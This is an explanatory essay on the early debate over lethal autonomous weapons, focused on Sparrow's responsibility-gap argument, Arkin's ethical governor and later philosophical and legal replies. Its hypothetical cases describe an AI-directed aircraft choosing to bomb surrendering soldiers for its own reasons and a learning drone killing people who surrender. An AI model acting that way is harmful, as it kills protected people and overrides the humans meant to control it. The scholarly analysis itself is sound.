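# Ethical Governors and Responsibility Gaps: The Early Debate over Lethal Robots

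## What did people mean by a lethal robot in the 2000s?

An autonomous weapon system, also called a "lethal autonomous robot" or "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Between about 2004 and 2013, a small group of roboticists, philosophers and arms-control experts argued over whether armies should have such weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology with funding from the US Army, thought software might keep an armed robot within the laws of war. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a robot did. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubted that a machine could tell a civilian from a fighter. Sparrow and Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with two others in 2009.

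### The weapons of the time

Few weapons in service came close to meeting the definition. The best known military robot was the Predator, a remotely operated American aircraft that carried two Hellfire missiles. Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* describes crews sitting at consoles on an air base in the Nevada desert, thousands of miles from the fighting. Predators had flown 250,000 hours by June 2007 and passed a million in 2010. The aircraft could find its own way to a set of coordinates, but a remote operator made the final decision to release a missile, according to *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy by Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008).

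The ground robot SWORDS was a machine gun mounted on the Talon, a small bomb-disposal robot that ran on treads. A soldier fired the gun from a terminal. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* (2005) reported that SWORDS cost $200,000 and carried 300 to 350 rounds, depending on the gun. The army sent three to Iraq in 2007, but Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reported that they sat behind sandbags and did not patrol because senior commanders worried about safety. Accounts of what had gone wrong differ. Sharkey cites an army executive who said that the gun had moved when it should not have. Lin and colleagues mention early press reports that the robots had aimed at friendly soldiers, and later reports that denied it.

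The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a more radical idea, a miniature jet-powered munition that would look for its own targets. According to a programme description posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it was meant to be launched from at least 90 miles away, cost no more than $30,000 on average, and search for, identify and destroy missile launchers, air defences and armoured vehicles by itself. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) adds that it was to search an area of 33 square miles with a laser radar and choose one of three warhead settings to suit what it found. LOCAAS never operated this way in service. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests LowCost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) describes the manufacturer's October 2005 test flight, in which a human operator could redirect the munition, and Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack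 System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled.

The most ambitious plan was the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which mainly aimed to replace the army's battle tank with a network of vehicles, sensors and guns light enough to travel in a transport plane. Many of these parts, perhaps all, would be able to run without a crew. Journalists called it a "robot army", due by 2012, and Sparrow thought the phrase not unreasonable. When Sparrow wrote to the project's manager in 2002, the officer was quick to insist that a human would approve any decision to fire.

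Two guns on fixed mounts came closer to the definition than any of these. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire cannon on American warships, detects an incoming missile, tracks it, judges the threat and fires without a human pulling the trigger. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border between the two Koreas, could fire manually or fully automatically. Its designers had an easy version of the targeting problem, since South Korea presumed anyone who entered the demilitarized zone to be an enemy. Lin and colleagues concluded at the end of 2008 that no weapon in the field had full autonomy "in a wide context". The debate was therefore mostly about machines that did not exist yet, and its participants could each imagine a different one.

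### Three meanings of "autonomous"

In its weakest sense, the word means "fire and forget". A person chooses the target and launches the weapon, which then steers itself to the target. Sparrow thought such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those that other modern long-range weapons raise.

Engineers usually meant something stronger, a machine that chooses its targets under rules people have written for it. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin defines autonomy as the ability to designate and engage a target without additional human intervention once someone has given the robot its task. He excludes the philosopher's sense of the word, which involves free will and moral agency, in a footnote. In an essay published by UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, he compares the robot to a soldier, who also receives a mission from a commander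 and may use force only in support of it. Lin and colleagues similarly consider a machine autonomous if it can operate in the real world for extended periods without outside control, even when its program fixes in advance what it will do in each circumstance.

Sparrow's argument concerns a third kind of machine, one that acts on reasons of its own. Its actions depend on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and it revises those states as it learns. Its behaviour would be hard to predict but not random. Sparrow does not claim that anyone has built such a machine, and takes no position on whether anyone will. Sparrow takes seriously the forecasts of writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who expected machines to match and then exceed human intelligence, and asks what would follow if armies used such machines.

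Suppose an air force sends a robot aircraft to destroy tanks in a valley. If it is a fire-and-forget weapon, an officer has already chosen a tank and the aircraft only has to reach it. The kind of aircraft Arkin described would scan the valley, compare each vehicle with stored descriptions of enemy tanks, and attack any that matched if its rules allowed it. The kind Sparrow described might have learned from earlier missions that fuel trucks matter more than tanks, and attack the trucks instead.

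Much later disagreement goes back to this difference. Arkin says that robots lack moral agency, so a human must always bear responsibility for their use, as with any other weapon. Sparrow says that an autonomous agent's actions are by definition its own, so nobody else can be held responsible for them. Each conclusion follows fairly directly from the writer's definition, and both could be right about different machines. Sparrow added to the confusion by including cruise missiles and torpedoes in the list of "autonomous weapon systems" at the start of the 2007 paper, although its main argument does not apply to them.

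The dispute is also about substance, since a robot could meet Arkin's definition, with no will of its own, and still be complicated enough to surprise the people who sent it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later settled on a definition that covers such robots: a weapon that people can assign to find and choose targets without human oversight, and that is so complex that even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. The second condition is meant to exclude the Phalanx. Sparrow also thought the difficulty of defining autonomy explained much of why the literature was "so vexed".

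### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody approves the attacks or watches to stop them. The Predator and SWORDS had a human in the loop. LOCAAS's designers first planned it without one, but the 2005 test included one, so the same hardware can fall into different categories.

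Sharkey quotes a 2009 US Air Force plan in which people would move from being "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. According to the plan, advances in artificial intelligence would also let machines make combat decisions without necessarily requiring human input. One reason for this shift was that the services wanted a single soldier or pilot to direct many robots, and one person cannot steer several at once.

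Sparrow expected militaries to gradually give up human approval for other reasons too. Air combat was getting too fast for human reactions, and an enemy could jam or destroy the radio links on which remote control depends. Once one country had robots that could fight without approval, others would have a strong incentive to follow. Even a human who makes the final decision does not necessarily control very much. In Sparrow's example, a fighter pilot decides whether to shoot, but relies on a computer that has already turned raw radar data into icons marked friend or foe.

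Arkin, by contrast, used "in the loop" broadly. He wrote in his UNODA essay that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level" because a commander defines the mission. By that standard, almost any weapon has a human in the loop, including one that picks every target itself, so the phrase no longer separates the cases people were arguing about. The essay also cites a Pentagon advisory panel that recommended in 2012 abandoning the debate over levels of autonomy.

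People outside the specialist debate seemed to care whether a soldier controlled the robot. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin report a 2007 online survey with 430 usable responses. On average across six military roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat, 85% of respondents accepted the use of a human soldier, 73% a robot under a soldier's control and 51% an autonomous robot. Acceptance therefore fell more between the controlled robot and the autonomous one than between the soldier and the controlled robot. The respondents had volunteered and over half had experience in robotics research, so the survey does not measure public opinion at large.

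### The rules a robot would have to obey

Just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of armed conflict, separates when a state may go to war from how it may fight. The debate over robots was almost entirely about the second question, known as *jus in bello*. The corresponding law is international humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, which includes the Geneva and Hague conventions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) names three rules of this law as especially important for protecting civilians: distinction, proportionality and military necessity.

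Distinction, which many early papers call discrimination, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. A soldier may shoot at the gunman on a roof, but not at the family sheltering on the floor below. The rule also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Sharkey points out that the treaties give a programmer little guidance, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian essentially as anyone who is not a combatant. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

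Proportionality allows attacks on lawful targets that will kill civilians, as long as the expected harm to them is not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. A commander might lawfully shell an ammunition depot knowing that a civilian driver nearby could die, but not level a crowded apartment block to kill one sniper. Sharkey sees the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century, as the basis of this rule. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes do something that will foreseeably cause harm, if the harm is neither the aim nor the means and the good at stake is large enough. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that soldiers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians, even at some risk to themselves, and Arkin adopted this requirement.

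Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military aim requires. An army may use artillery shells to drive an enemy off a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon that kills everything for miles around. Lin and colleagues, who give this example, treat it as a matter of proportionality, and writers in the field often conflated the two rules. But an attack can break one rule without breaking the other. Sparrow notes that an attack may be needlessly destructive even when there is no risk of killing a civilian.

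Rules of engagement, by contrast, are orders that a military authority issues to a particular force or for a particular mission about when its members may or must use force. Soldiers at a checkpoint might be ordered to hold their fire until a car has driven past two warning signs and continued after a warning shot. Such orders may be stricter than the laws of war but may not permit what those laws forbid. Lin and colleagues saw a possible advantage in robots here, since a properly programmed one would not carry out an unlawful order that a soldier might follow.

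### Machine ethics by 2007

The idea of programming such rules into a robot came out of machine ethics, then a young field of research on how to build machines that act on moral rules or judgments. Arkin's essay for UNODA quotes a hopeful 2004 workshop paper in which Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen saw "every reason to believe that ethically sensitive machines can be created". The essay also lists difficulties that others had described by 2006: moral principles are abstract, their terms mean different things in different settings, and they often conflict, with no clear way to decide between them. Lin and colleagues sort the methods into top-down, where programmers write in the principles; bottom-up, where a machine learns good conduct from experience; and mixtures of the two. Philosophers also disagreed about which moral theory to use. This problem seemed avoidable in war,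 because states had already agreed on rules that an engineer could try to encode without first settling what morality requires.

Arkin's answer was the ethical governor, a software component that would check each proposed attack against the encoded rules and block any that broke them. Sparrow's objection would apply even if such software usually worked, because it concerned cases where a robot did something that would be a crime if a soldier did it. Together they raised the debate's two central questions, which were whether a machine could obey the rules of war and who would be responsible when it did not.

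## Who is to blame if a robot commits a war crime?

The problem got its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias wrote about lifts, toy dogs and a rover on Mars, and mentioned the military only once, when he included missile targeting systems in a list of machines that act out of their makers' sight. He had come to philosophy from computer programming, and he wanted to know what happens to the ordinary rules of blame when a machine keeps learning after it has left the factory.

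Matthias holds that it is fair to blame a person only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among several courses of action. With most machines, the operating manual determines who had that control. The manufacturer states what the device will do, and anyone who then uses it as directed takes on responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. Sometimes nobody is at fault. A technician who steers a Mars rover by radio, through a sandstorm and with a 20-minute signal delay, may lose it in a hole, and society bears the loss.

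Now suppose that the rover steers itself and learns. It stores a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. Then it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on records it had collected on Mars, not on anything in the program. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them. He defines the responsibility gap as the cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

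Much of Matthias's paper explains how programmers lost control over how their machines behave. In a conventional program they wrote every line, so any error was theirs and they could find it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it from outside. A system that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error while in use, so it keeps changing after the tests and has to make mistakes to improve. A lift that learns a building's traffic this way might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, even if its maker could prove that waiting times would eventually reach their minimum. Matthias does not think such a statistical guarantee establishes who is responsible for that half hour.

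Having a person check each decision would solve the problem only where a suitable person is available. Matthias gave the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check the results, nobody would need the program. In other cases, the machine works too fast for a human to follow. He thought that society would not give up such machines, and concluded that law and morality would have to change. Nearly twenty years later, in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he said that the gap still had no accepted solution and was widening.

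### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow seems to have come to the problem independently of Matthias. "Killer Robots" does not cite Matthias's paper or use his phrase, and Sparrow's exchange with the manager of the US Army's robot project took place two years before that paper came out. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), he recalled that he had been using robots to think about the moral status of other creatures when he noticed how much robotics research the military funded. One promotional article about a guided weapon was titled "This bomb can think before it acts", and he wondered in what sense that could be true.

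Sparrow's central case is an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, threaten nobody, and have clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine knew the situation and had reasons for what it did. He suggests that it might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who were watching, or that it might have acted to avenge robot comrades. A human pilot who did the same thing would immediately face a war crimes charge.

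Revenge makes the case sound like science fiction, but an endnote offers a more ordinary version. The robot may simply have weighed factors its makers specified, such as preserving friendly forces, lowering enemy morale and finding out how well new munitions work, and calculated that it should bomb. An observer would then describe the result in terms of reasons. This version is easier to believe, but it weakens the case a little, because somebody chose those factors, and a robot that kills prisoners to lower enemy morale looks badly designed.

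Sparrow does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To fight a just war, it must be possible to fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It is therefore wrong to use a weapon whose nature typically makes this impossible.
3. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold its programmers responsible for the people it kills.
4. It is also unfair to hold the officer who sent it responsible.
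5. It makes no sense to hold the weapon itself responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. There are no other candidates.

Conclusion: it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow leaves the sixth premise implicit, and never considers the ministers who approved the weapon or the state that bought it. The word "typically" in the second premise allows for accidents, since he accepts that in any war nobody is justly to blame for some of the deaths. He objects to a weapon that routinely causes such deaths.

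The example of a war crime makes the question vivid, but the first premise also covers lawful killings. A robot that attacked only enemy soldiers who had not surrendered would still violate that premise if nobody could be held responsible for its choice of whom to kill. Better software for recognising civilians would therefore not be enough to answer the objection.

### Why someone must answer for the dead

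Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that if war is to have any morality at all, the least that soldiers owe the people they kill is that someone takes responsibility for the decision, or at least can be held responsible for it. Otherwise they treat the enemy "like vermin". He took this idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and explained it more fully in a later paper. According to Nagel, even hostile treatment of a person must be aimed at him as a person, so that he could recognise himself as its object. Sparrow takes this to require a relationship between killer and victim that persists even in combat.

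The dead soldier's relatives are also entitled to know why he died, which for Sparrow includes who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. A robot's records might provide something like reasons, but they would not provide a person who was responsible.

If nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, prosecutions have no point, and armies will fight without fear of them. Sparrow adds that the rules of war must apply to someone. The rule of distinction, for example, presupposes an attacker who can be blamed for breaking it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, quote Michael Walzer to the same effect: "if there are recognizable war crimes, there must be recognizable criminals".

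The appeal to consequences is probably the weakest of these arguments. On that view, punishment matters mainly because it deters crimes, so it would matter less if a robot rarely committed any. The appeal to respect does not depend on how often the robot goes wrong. But anyone who cares only about the number of innocent deaths has little reason to accept that appeal, and for them the first premise would have to rest on evidence about how robots affect the conduct of war, which did not exist in 2007.

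Sparrow tries to show that people already accept the premise by applying it to landmines. People usually object that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. He suggests the problem could also be that, when a mine explodes, nobody has taken responsibility for deciding that this particular person should die. The comparison partly works against him, since people are quick to blame whoever laid the mines. In an endnote, he concedes that people also hold the users of weapons of mass destruction responsible. He answers that the user of such a weapon can be expected to know that it will kill civilians, and that there is no plausible alternative person to blame, whereas neither may be true of a robot.

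### The programmer, the officer and the machine

If the aircraft was not supposed to bomb prisoners, the most obvious people to blame are its designers. Sparrow agrees that they are to blame if they were negligent, but gives two reasons why they might not have been. First, they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. This resembles Matthias's point about operating manuals, and it only shifts the question of blame to someone else. Second, an autonomous machine can, by definition, make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. As it learns, its decisions come to reflect its experience as much as its original program, so Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

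Armed forces preferred to blame the officer who gave the order, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow concedes that this comparison may be close enough if a robot is autonomous only in the sense that it is unpredictable.

He thinks it fails once the weapon really chooses its targets. If autonomy were just a kind of scatter, more autonomous weapons would be less accurate. Yet the promoters of "smart" weapons advertise them as more accurate, and some hope they will learn to tell civilians from soldiers. In his view, these machines differ from other weapons because an officer's orders influence what they do without determining it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare the officer to a commander of human subordinates. The commander is responsible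 for what her subordinates do in carrying out her orders, but not for what they do in defiance of them.

Sparrow admits that the sense in which the robot "could" do otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious", because explaining it would require a theory of free will. This leaves a serious gap in the case for the fourth premise. Relying on the robot's ability to do otherwise also separates him from Matthias, for whom it is enough that nobody could predict or control what the machine would do. Sparrow makes much the same appeal to unpredictability when he excuses the programmers, but says it is not what matters when he discusses the officer. On his account, a learning machine of the sort Matthias described, with no ends of its own, might be no different from artillery.

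The remaining candidate is the robot itself. Sparrow says that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a proper object of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. He considers how an army might punish a robot. The army could dock the robot's wages, if it had any, or restrain it, give electric shocks to its damage sensors, or destroy it. These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he does not think they would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. A bereaved mother would not be satisfied to hear that the robot had friction in its gears, or that it had lost its internet connection and could no longer play chess. For a measure to count as punishment, he says, people who later learned that the robot was innocent would have to think they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

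Very few machines could suffer in the way punishment requires, and Sparrow believes that none ever will. A machine that did would be a person in the moral sense, and the people who sent it to fight would have obligations to it. Its destruction would be as bad as a soldier's death, so armies would lose much of their reason for using robots, which was to spare their soldiers' lives. The argument assumes that punishment requires suffering. Sparrow notes that punishment understood as rehabilitation might not, but this matters little here because Arkin also denies that robots are moral agents.

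### Between a tool and a person

The idea of a machine independent enough to excuse its commander but not to take the blame itself is odd, and Sparrow illustrates it with child soldiers. Children make decisions and act on them, and are far more autonomous than any robot of the time. But below a certain age they cannot grasp the full moral significance of what they do, or the connection between a punishment and a crime, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible. The adults who send them into battle do not fully control them either, and Sparrow writes that no one was in control when child armies fought in Angola and Liberia.

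He says the trouble is that the child is the one acting and so may do something else, not that the child is unreliable. A child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height.

From this Sparrow builds a general scale. Things with little or no autonomy, such as a rifle, are at the bottom, and whoever uses them is responsible for what they do. Full moral agents are at the top and answer for themselves. Between them is a region with blurred edges, containing agents complex enough that their actions no longer belong to the person who set them in motion, but not developed enough to bear responsibility. He expects robots to enter this region from below and stay there for the foreseeable future. Simpson and Müller call the result a "near-autonomy" responsibility gap, and suggest that most teenagers are in it.

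People usually treat anything between a tool and a person as one or the other. An army could do the same with robots by declaring the commanding officer responsible. Sparrow thinks this is the only available solution, but an unjust one, because the officer might be punished for something he could not control. He concludes that, for the foreseeable future, using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. This is a more qualified conclusion than the claim that nobody can be responsible.

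Champagne and Tonkens describe a choice between irrationally blaming a machine that feels nothing and unfairly blaming a person who did not commit the crime. They point out that this dilemma applies only to robots sophisticated enough to choose their own ends but not sophisticated enough to feel pain or pleasure. The remote-controlled weapons of the 2000s were well outside that range. An officer who agreed beforehand to take the blame might have no grounds to call it unfair. Both Champagne and Tonkens's own reply to the dilemma and the "responsibility advisor" in Arkin's design are based on this idea.

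The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, that the officer is excused. Few people want to try a robot for war crimes, and programmers who give fair warning pass responsibility on to the officer. Sparrow's principle is that nobody else can be responsible for an autonomous agent's actions. He derives it from a description of full autonomy, in which the agent acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen. But a fully autonomous robot could presumably answer for itself. The robots that cause the problem are only partly autonomous, and for them the principle is much less obvious. In an endnote, Sparrow calls the principle an oversimplification even for full agents, since other people can share responsibility for helping them or for creating the circumstances in which they act. The fourth premise is then supported mainly by the comparison with child soldiers.

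Sparrow later doubted how widely his argument about responsibility applied. In a 2016 paper, he wrote that it had been controversial and probably depended on a richer idea of autonomy than the one he used there. Some of the weapons that laboratories were planning seemed likely to have no agency, and arguably just transmitted their users' intentions. He raised a different objection to these weapons, that sending a robot to kill someone expresses disrespect whether or not an officer is responsible.

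### Would human approval solve the problem?

If an officer had to approve every attack, there would be someone to blame. Sparrow accepted that this would avoid the dilemma in the short to medium term, but he did not expect this arrangement to last, given the pressures of speed, jamming and competition between states. More fundamentally, a military that buys weapons for their autonomy has little reason to forbid them from using it. Sparrow later added that submarines have to stay out of contact before and during combat to avoid detection, so nobody could supervise a robot submarine then.

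This is a prediction about what armies will do, and the main argument does not depend on it. Premises 1 to 6 could all be true of weapons that nobody used, either because states kept a human in the loop or because an enforceable ban was in place. But the prediction helps explain why someone persuaded by the argument might want a treaty, since no state could easily hold back alone.

Sparrow also doubted that giving a human the final decision would always settle who is to blame. In his example, a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe might shoot down the wrong aircraft because the computer made a mistake. Sparrow thought missile defence raised the same problem on a larger scale. A system tracking dozens or hundreds of real and dummy warheads would have to rely on artificial intelligence, and so would the human deciding whether to launch a counter-strike.

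These examples extend the problem far beyond killer robots, but they also change it. A program that sorts radar signals into friend and foe does not choose its own ends, so it belongs with the tools at the bottom of Sparrow's scale. The pilot's excuse, if he has one, is that he had no time to check the information and no way of knowing it was wrong. That is closer to Matthias's gap, which requires only a loss of control.

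The same question arises with the large language models that armed forces are considering for use in command. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Matthias on how teams of humans and machines can obscure who is responsible, and treats clearer rules of accountability as a precondition for using such models. It also warns of "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by blaming the algorithm. An officer who says the computer chose the target may be describing a real responsibility gap or using the idea of one as an excuse.

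## Is there really a responsibility gap?

Philosophers and lawyers have attacked almost every premise of Sparrow's argument, and their objections are easiest to compare when applied to a single case. A colonel sends an armed drone to patrol a valley and attack enemy infantry, with orders to spare anyone who surrenders. The army's tests found that it mistook one surrender in 200 for an attack, and the colonel has read the results. But the drone keeps learning in the field. In several fights, enemy soldiers drop their packs just before they open fire, and the drone learns to treat dropping things as a sign of attack. In the third week, nine soldiers throw down their rifles in front of it, and it kills them. Nobody ordered this or broke a regulation, and nobody had measured how often the drone was by then misreading surrenders.

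In Sparrow's own example, the machine knows that the soldiers are surrendering. The valley drone instead makes a mistake, which is probably the more likely kind of failure.

### Someone in the chain of command

Armies already have a way of dealing with subordinates who do unexpected things. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) describes the military hierarchy as a system that distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of each. If a robot works inside that system, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does, which adds candidates that Sparrow left out. In the valley, the colonel would be responsible for using the drone there, and the officials for the policy of letting it keep learning.

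Sparrow could reply that there may be no responsibility to share. Patrick Taylor Smith's *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) describes cases in which everyone does what they can to foresee failures, and the weapon still makes an unlawful attack because of how it interacts with its surroundings. Smith looks to collective responsibility for an answer. The valley is probably not such a case, because letting a weapon change what it classifies as an attack for three weeks without retesting it looks negligent. Quite a few supposed gaps may shrink in the same way once someone fills in the details.

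Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives a more careful defence of holding the commander responsible. On his definition, a gap exists when a machine that can act but is not a moral agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be. He grants Sparrow that responsibility requires control, and defines control strictly. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

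- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this test the colonel did not control the killing of these nine men, because on a slightly different patrol the drone would have met other soldiers, or none, but she did control whether it went out, and so whether it put anyone at risk. Himmelreich calls the killing a "particular outcome" and the risk a "probabilistic outcome", and argues that control over the risk is enough to meet the requirement. He imagines a killer operating a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer does not control which of them dies, but he is clearly responsible. The colonel, unlike the killer, meant well, so Himmelreich adds a second example. The head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save a climber, and both the climber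 and a ranger die. The team's head may not be to blame, but she still has to answer for her decision to take the risk.

The same reasoning applies to Sparrow's original case, since a commander who deploys a robot takes the risk that it will fail to recognise prisoners or choose to kill them. Himmelreich also thinks commanders can foresee such failures, because everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people.

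He sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular killing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular killing. He rejects the third. Other philosophers reject the second. Some of them trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, and would say that a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he could no longer avoid, because he chose to drink.

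Himmelreich's solution concedes a lot to Sparrow. Strictly speaking, it holds the colonel responsible for taking a risk, the same one she took on every earlier patrol when nothing went wrong, and not for the nine men's deaths. The responsibility he has in mind is mostly a duty to explain and perhaps apologise. He leaves open when a commander is also to blame, and how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk she took. The second question is harder to settle when the drone learns. The colonel accepted an error rate of one in 200. If the true rate had risen to one in five by the third week, she was taking a risk that nobody had described to her, although she knew the drone was learning and could have asked.

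The colonel might also find it hard to explain what happened. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms, still treats the gap as real and separates several versions of it. In one, nobody can legitimately be blamed for a harm, and in another, the people involved cannot explain a decision to others. The colonel can say why she sent the drone, but perhaps not why it fired, so Himmelreich's argument might close the first gap and leave the second open. *Find the Gap* (2024) adds that large organisations often cut their members off from the people they harm, so even those who could bear responsibility never have to face the victims.

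*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander had control because she could choose whether to activate the weapon. By itself, this reasoning would also make parents responsible for what their grown children do, so the argument also depends on the paper's other claim, that an AI system is not an agent at all.

### What could a court do?

US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. An officer can lose her post on that basis, but a criminal conviction requires more. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Courts would have to stretch this doctrine to cover drones, because it presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone has no criminal intent.

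Recklessness is a more promising ground for conviction. A person is reckless if she knowingly takes an unjustified risk, even if she hopes that nothing will happen. In a 2016 chapter on autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Neha Jain considered recklessness and negligence as grounds for convicting individuals. A colonel who relied on the test results would probably not be reckless, but one who had heard that the drone was misreading people who dropped things would be reckless to send it out. International courts do not all accept this standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

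A law that punishes recklessness would not cover the colonel who was careful but unlucky, and Sparrow's argument is about her. Researchers at GIGA, an institute for international studies in Hamburg, similarly argue that no single person understands or controls an autonomous weapon well enough to bear legal guilt for what it does. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) also concludes that the law on who is responsible when such weapons kill the wrong person has not caught up with the weapons already in service. Legislators could change this, but if they simply declared the commander guilty in every case, they would be adopting the solution Sparrow considers unjust.

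### Can someone volunteer for the blame?

Champagne and Tonkens accept that the officer does not control the robot, but deny that this makes it unfair to punish her. They propose that a person of high rank, such as a general or the president, sign a "blank check" before any robots go to war, accepting the blame for whatever the robots do. In their view, her agreement is enough to make her responsible, even if nothing else connects her to the killing. She would accept this condition in exchange for the prestige of her office, much as a ship's captain takes the blame for the officers under her, and would also receive the praise if a robot did something admirable. If nobody is willing to sign, they argue, the army should not use the robots.

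In the valley case, the general who signed would be punished for nine deaths even if she had never heard of the valley. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal in 2022. As *A Moral Bind?* (2023) summarises it, an army may use an autonomous weapon only if some human accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit".

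Accepting blame in advance probably does not make it deserved. Suppose a mother promises to serve any prison sentence her son earns while he is abroad. If a court held her to the promise, she could hardly complain, but she would not be guilty of his crime. Consent can transfer a burden from one person to another, so it helps with Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the officer. It does less for the people the robot killed. Their relatives wanted to know who decided that these men should die, but they would instead get somebody who had agreed to be punished for it. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that their proposal works like scapegoating without the arbitrariness. They answer the objection that blame requires some authorship of the act by saying that nobody has to accept that assumption, but they give little argument against it.

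A better defense of the blank check is that a general who signs without asking how the drone changes as it learns is careless with other people's lives and deserves blame for that. But then she is blamed for deciding to take a risk, as in Himmelreich's account, and the signature mainly makes her easier to find and gives her a reason to be careful. These are real benefits if officers feel free to refuse. Champagne and Tonkens say that anyone who forces an officer to sign becomes responsible in her place. But an officer who wants a promotion can also feel forced to sign if the promotion depends on it.

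### The robot decides nothing

Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) argues that a machine capable of real decisions would be a genuine agent, responsible for what it does. If the machine is not an agent, Robillard argues, it is something like an institution in physical form, which carries out the decisions of the people who designed and deployed it. Assigning blame is then the familiar problem of dividing responsibility within a large group.

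Sparrow could answer with his child soldiers, who fit neither description. But a user can still be responsible for what a machine does even if the machine has some agency. Sebastian Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) accepts that current AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, and suggests that people are responsible for what these systems do because they use them as instruments. Similarly, a man who sets his dog on a neighbour is responsible for the bite, even though the dog has some agency.

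Robillard's claim is only partly true when the machine learns. Nobody on the colonel's side decided that dropping things meant an attack. If the idea came from any person, it came from the enemy soldiers who dropped their packs. The people on the colonel's side decided to let the drone form such rules, and they are responsible for that decision. Himmelreich left open how much responsibility they also bear for the result. Matthias's responsibility gap never depended on robots being agents, so denying that they are agents does not answer him.

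Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, has worked out what keeping control of autonomous weapons might involve. In his 2023 taxonomy, he stresses how varied these weapons are. Some are purely mechanical and others use AI, and some target people while others target equipment, so an objection to one type may not apply to the rest. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases somebody will be clearly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it.

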